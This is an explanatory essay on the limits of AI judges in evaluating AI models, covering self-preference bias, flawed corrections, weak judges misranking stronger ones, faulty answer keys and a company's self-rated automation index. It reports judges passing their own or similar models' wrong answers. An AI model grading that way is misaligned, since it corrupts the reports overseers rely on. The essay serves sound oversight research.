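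There is good evidence that AI judges favour models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) first measured how alike models were, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because both are right. The remaining agreement came largely from shared mistakes.

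Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers right for a small model from its own family and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, which is from another company. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small model got 41% right and Llama got 51%.

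Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not be enough. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They note that their findings are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. The models are also old for late 2026, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

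Correcting a judge's verdicts can make the estimates worse if the correction ignores differences between the graded models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions whose answers were known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same pass rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, so someone who read only the corrected figure would have been very confident that the less accurate model was better.

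The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, yet its raw verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points. This is one comparison, and Fiedler wasn't testing for favouritism, so it doesn't refute Goel and colleagues. But it means nobody should assume that a judge's errors will favour models from its own family and correct for this by subtracting a few points from their scores.

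Measuring separate rates for each model helped. Fiedler used a method that relies less on a judge when its verdicts are less informative. It identified the right winner in biology, although the estimated lead was about 14 points. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, it put them within a point of each other, while the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other. Fiedler had found no clear difference in how well the judges graded the two models in mathematics, so passing that check doesn't show that shared rates are safe to use when models are close.

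A small sample will also miss a lot of favouritism. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the grader passes 40% of one family's wrong answers but 30% of another's, the experts would need about 350 wrong answers from each family. If the models are right 60% of the time, the experts would have to label nearly 900 answers from each. Running this test on questions that already have a reliable key costs much less.

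### Whether a judge can grade what it can't answer

An automated judge is often a practitioner, since it could attempt the questions itself. Krumdick and colleagues used this to test a claim close to the expert-only one. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and five of them also served as judges.

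In one task, the judge had to identify which of two answers was correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between the experts and GPT-4o, the model that did best on the finance questions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| What the judge could consult | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
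| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without help, GPT-4o graded answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Consulting its own answer made its grading worse on the questions it had got wrong, as we would expect of any grader using a wrong answer key. With an expert's answer to consult, it graded those questions almost as well as the ones it could answer.

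Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer to the questions it had got wrong raised its agreement from 0.30 to 0.83. Those questions may also have been harder to grade, but that alone would not explain the rise. GPT-4o could compare answers well enough but mostly lacked a correct one to compare them with. So the expert-only claim is roughly true of these judges only when they have no expert's answer to grade against. A small model with experts' answers could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

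However, the answer key has to be right. Across all five judges, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 with no reference answer and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. It was 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with an answer that GPT-4o had written and experts had approved, so experts can save time by checking answers instead of writing them. The risk is that a model will favour answers that resemble its own. On average, the judges were more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models', whatever reference they had, though experts' answers narrowed the difference.

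For some work, experts cannot write down an answer in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when a model graded AI answers to the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. For such work, experts have to keep grading at least a sample of the answers themselves.

### Grading a model that is better than the judge

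People most want automated judges for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge weaker than the models it grades can rank them in exactly the wrong order.

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key to grade two models. Both models get the same 80 right, but of the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15. The judge marks a model wrong whenever they disagree, so a model loses a mark for each question it gets right that the judge got wrong. The judge therefore gives A 95 and B 85, although their actual scores are 85 and 95.

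The effect can still be serious with real models, although they don't improve this neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers as the key for grading ten leading models on a general-knowledge benchmark, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, even though 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

An AI judge can agree with experts on most answers and still rank models in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with them on 90% of answers could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, if its errors all raised the first model's score and lowered the second's. Only models more than 20 points apart would then be certain to be ranked correctly, and leading models often differ by two or three points.

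### How many labels a judge can save

Companies use automated judges mainly to save experts' time, but the judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones saves little of it. Suppose experts label 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to measure the judge's pass rates, and the judge then grades a very large number of answers from the model that is right 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 52% to 69%. If the experts had instead marked 200 random answers from that model themselves, they would have got a narrower interval, about 53% to 67%, without using the judge.

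A better judge, one that passed 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, would narrow the margin to about 4 points either way with the same 200 labels. A company can also use fewer labels by reusing the judge's pass rates for other models, but that shortcut gave misleading results in Fiedler's comparisons.

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most expert labelling that any method could save. The method they study takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and corrects it by the average difference between the judge and experts on a smaller labelled set. For example, if the judge passes 66% of the large set, and on the labelled set it passes 65% while the experts pass 59%, the method subtracts 6 points and estimates a pass rate of 60%. The best version gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate poorly with the experts'.

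For right-or-wrong grading, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than this. With our 90% and 30% judge, it makes 200 labels as informative as about 325. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's grades are correct no more often than the graded model's answers, the method can at most double the value of the labels. The 200 labels would then be worth at most 400, however many answers the judge graded.

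In the main experiments, using an AI judge usually saved well under half of the expert labels, and it saved more than half only when a leading model graded a much weaker one. This limit of half may not apply where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where someone has trained a specialised judge on plenty of expert labels. In other cases, a company testing a new leading model should expect to pay for at least half the expert labels it would have needed without a judge.

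An organisation may also struggle to get the same experts again. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executives' decisions, notes that a new group of evaluators would give different numbers and that the original ones may no longer be available. The organisation can prepare by keeping its labelled answers and having any new group mark some of them. It should also have a new judge regrade old answers before comparing scores across years, because changing the judge can change every score.

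### When the answer key is wrong

If a model writes the answer key, self-certification can return unnoticed. The 40 older questions that Krumdick and colleagues borrowed came with reference answers by GPT-4. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or reached the right conclusion by invalid reasoning. A judge using that key would have graded partly by GPT-4's mistakes.

Answer keys can be wrong even after experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and discarding those with faulty tests or unclear instructions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least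 six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that could reject a correct repair, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones its model kept failing. This selection also made the audit better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, which would have inflated models' scores. A company that audits a test used to score its own models should also have someone check a random sample of the passes.

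OpenAI recommended using another set, SWE-bench Pro, for now. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems.

Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. In June 2026 it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Hard problems are especially likely to have undetected errors, since few people can check them.

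A faulty answer key is easier to correct than a faulty judge, because any expert can examine a particular answer and say what is wrong with it. Strong models can help find the errors. If several of them give the same answer and it differs from the key's, an expert should check that problem first, though the models may all be making the same mistake.

### A company that rates its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of research automation in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index, which has no conventional answer key, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads, under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings.

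Because most of the work is still human-led, wrongly counting even a modest share of it as led by Claude can greatly inflate the reported figure. Suppose the rater correctly counts 90% of the work that Claude leads. If it also wrongly counts 2% of the human-led work, a reported Claude-led share of 26% means a true share of about 27%. If it wrongly counts 20% of the human-led work, the true share is under 9%.

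The February figure of less than 1% is some reassurance, because a rater that wrongly counted 20% of human-led work would have produced a higher one. The August figure could be badly inflated only if the rater, or the kind of work it was rating, changed between the two months. Outside researchers could test this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the dates or the models' ratings.
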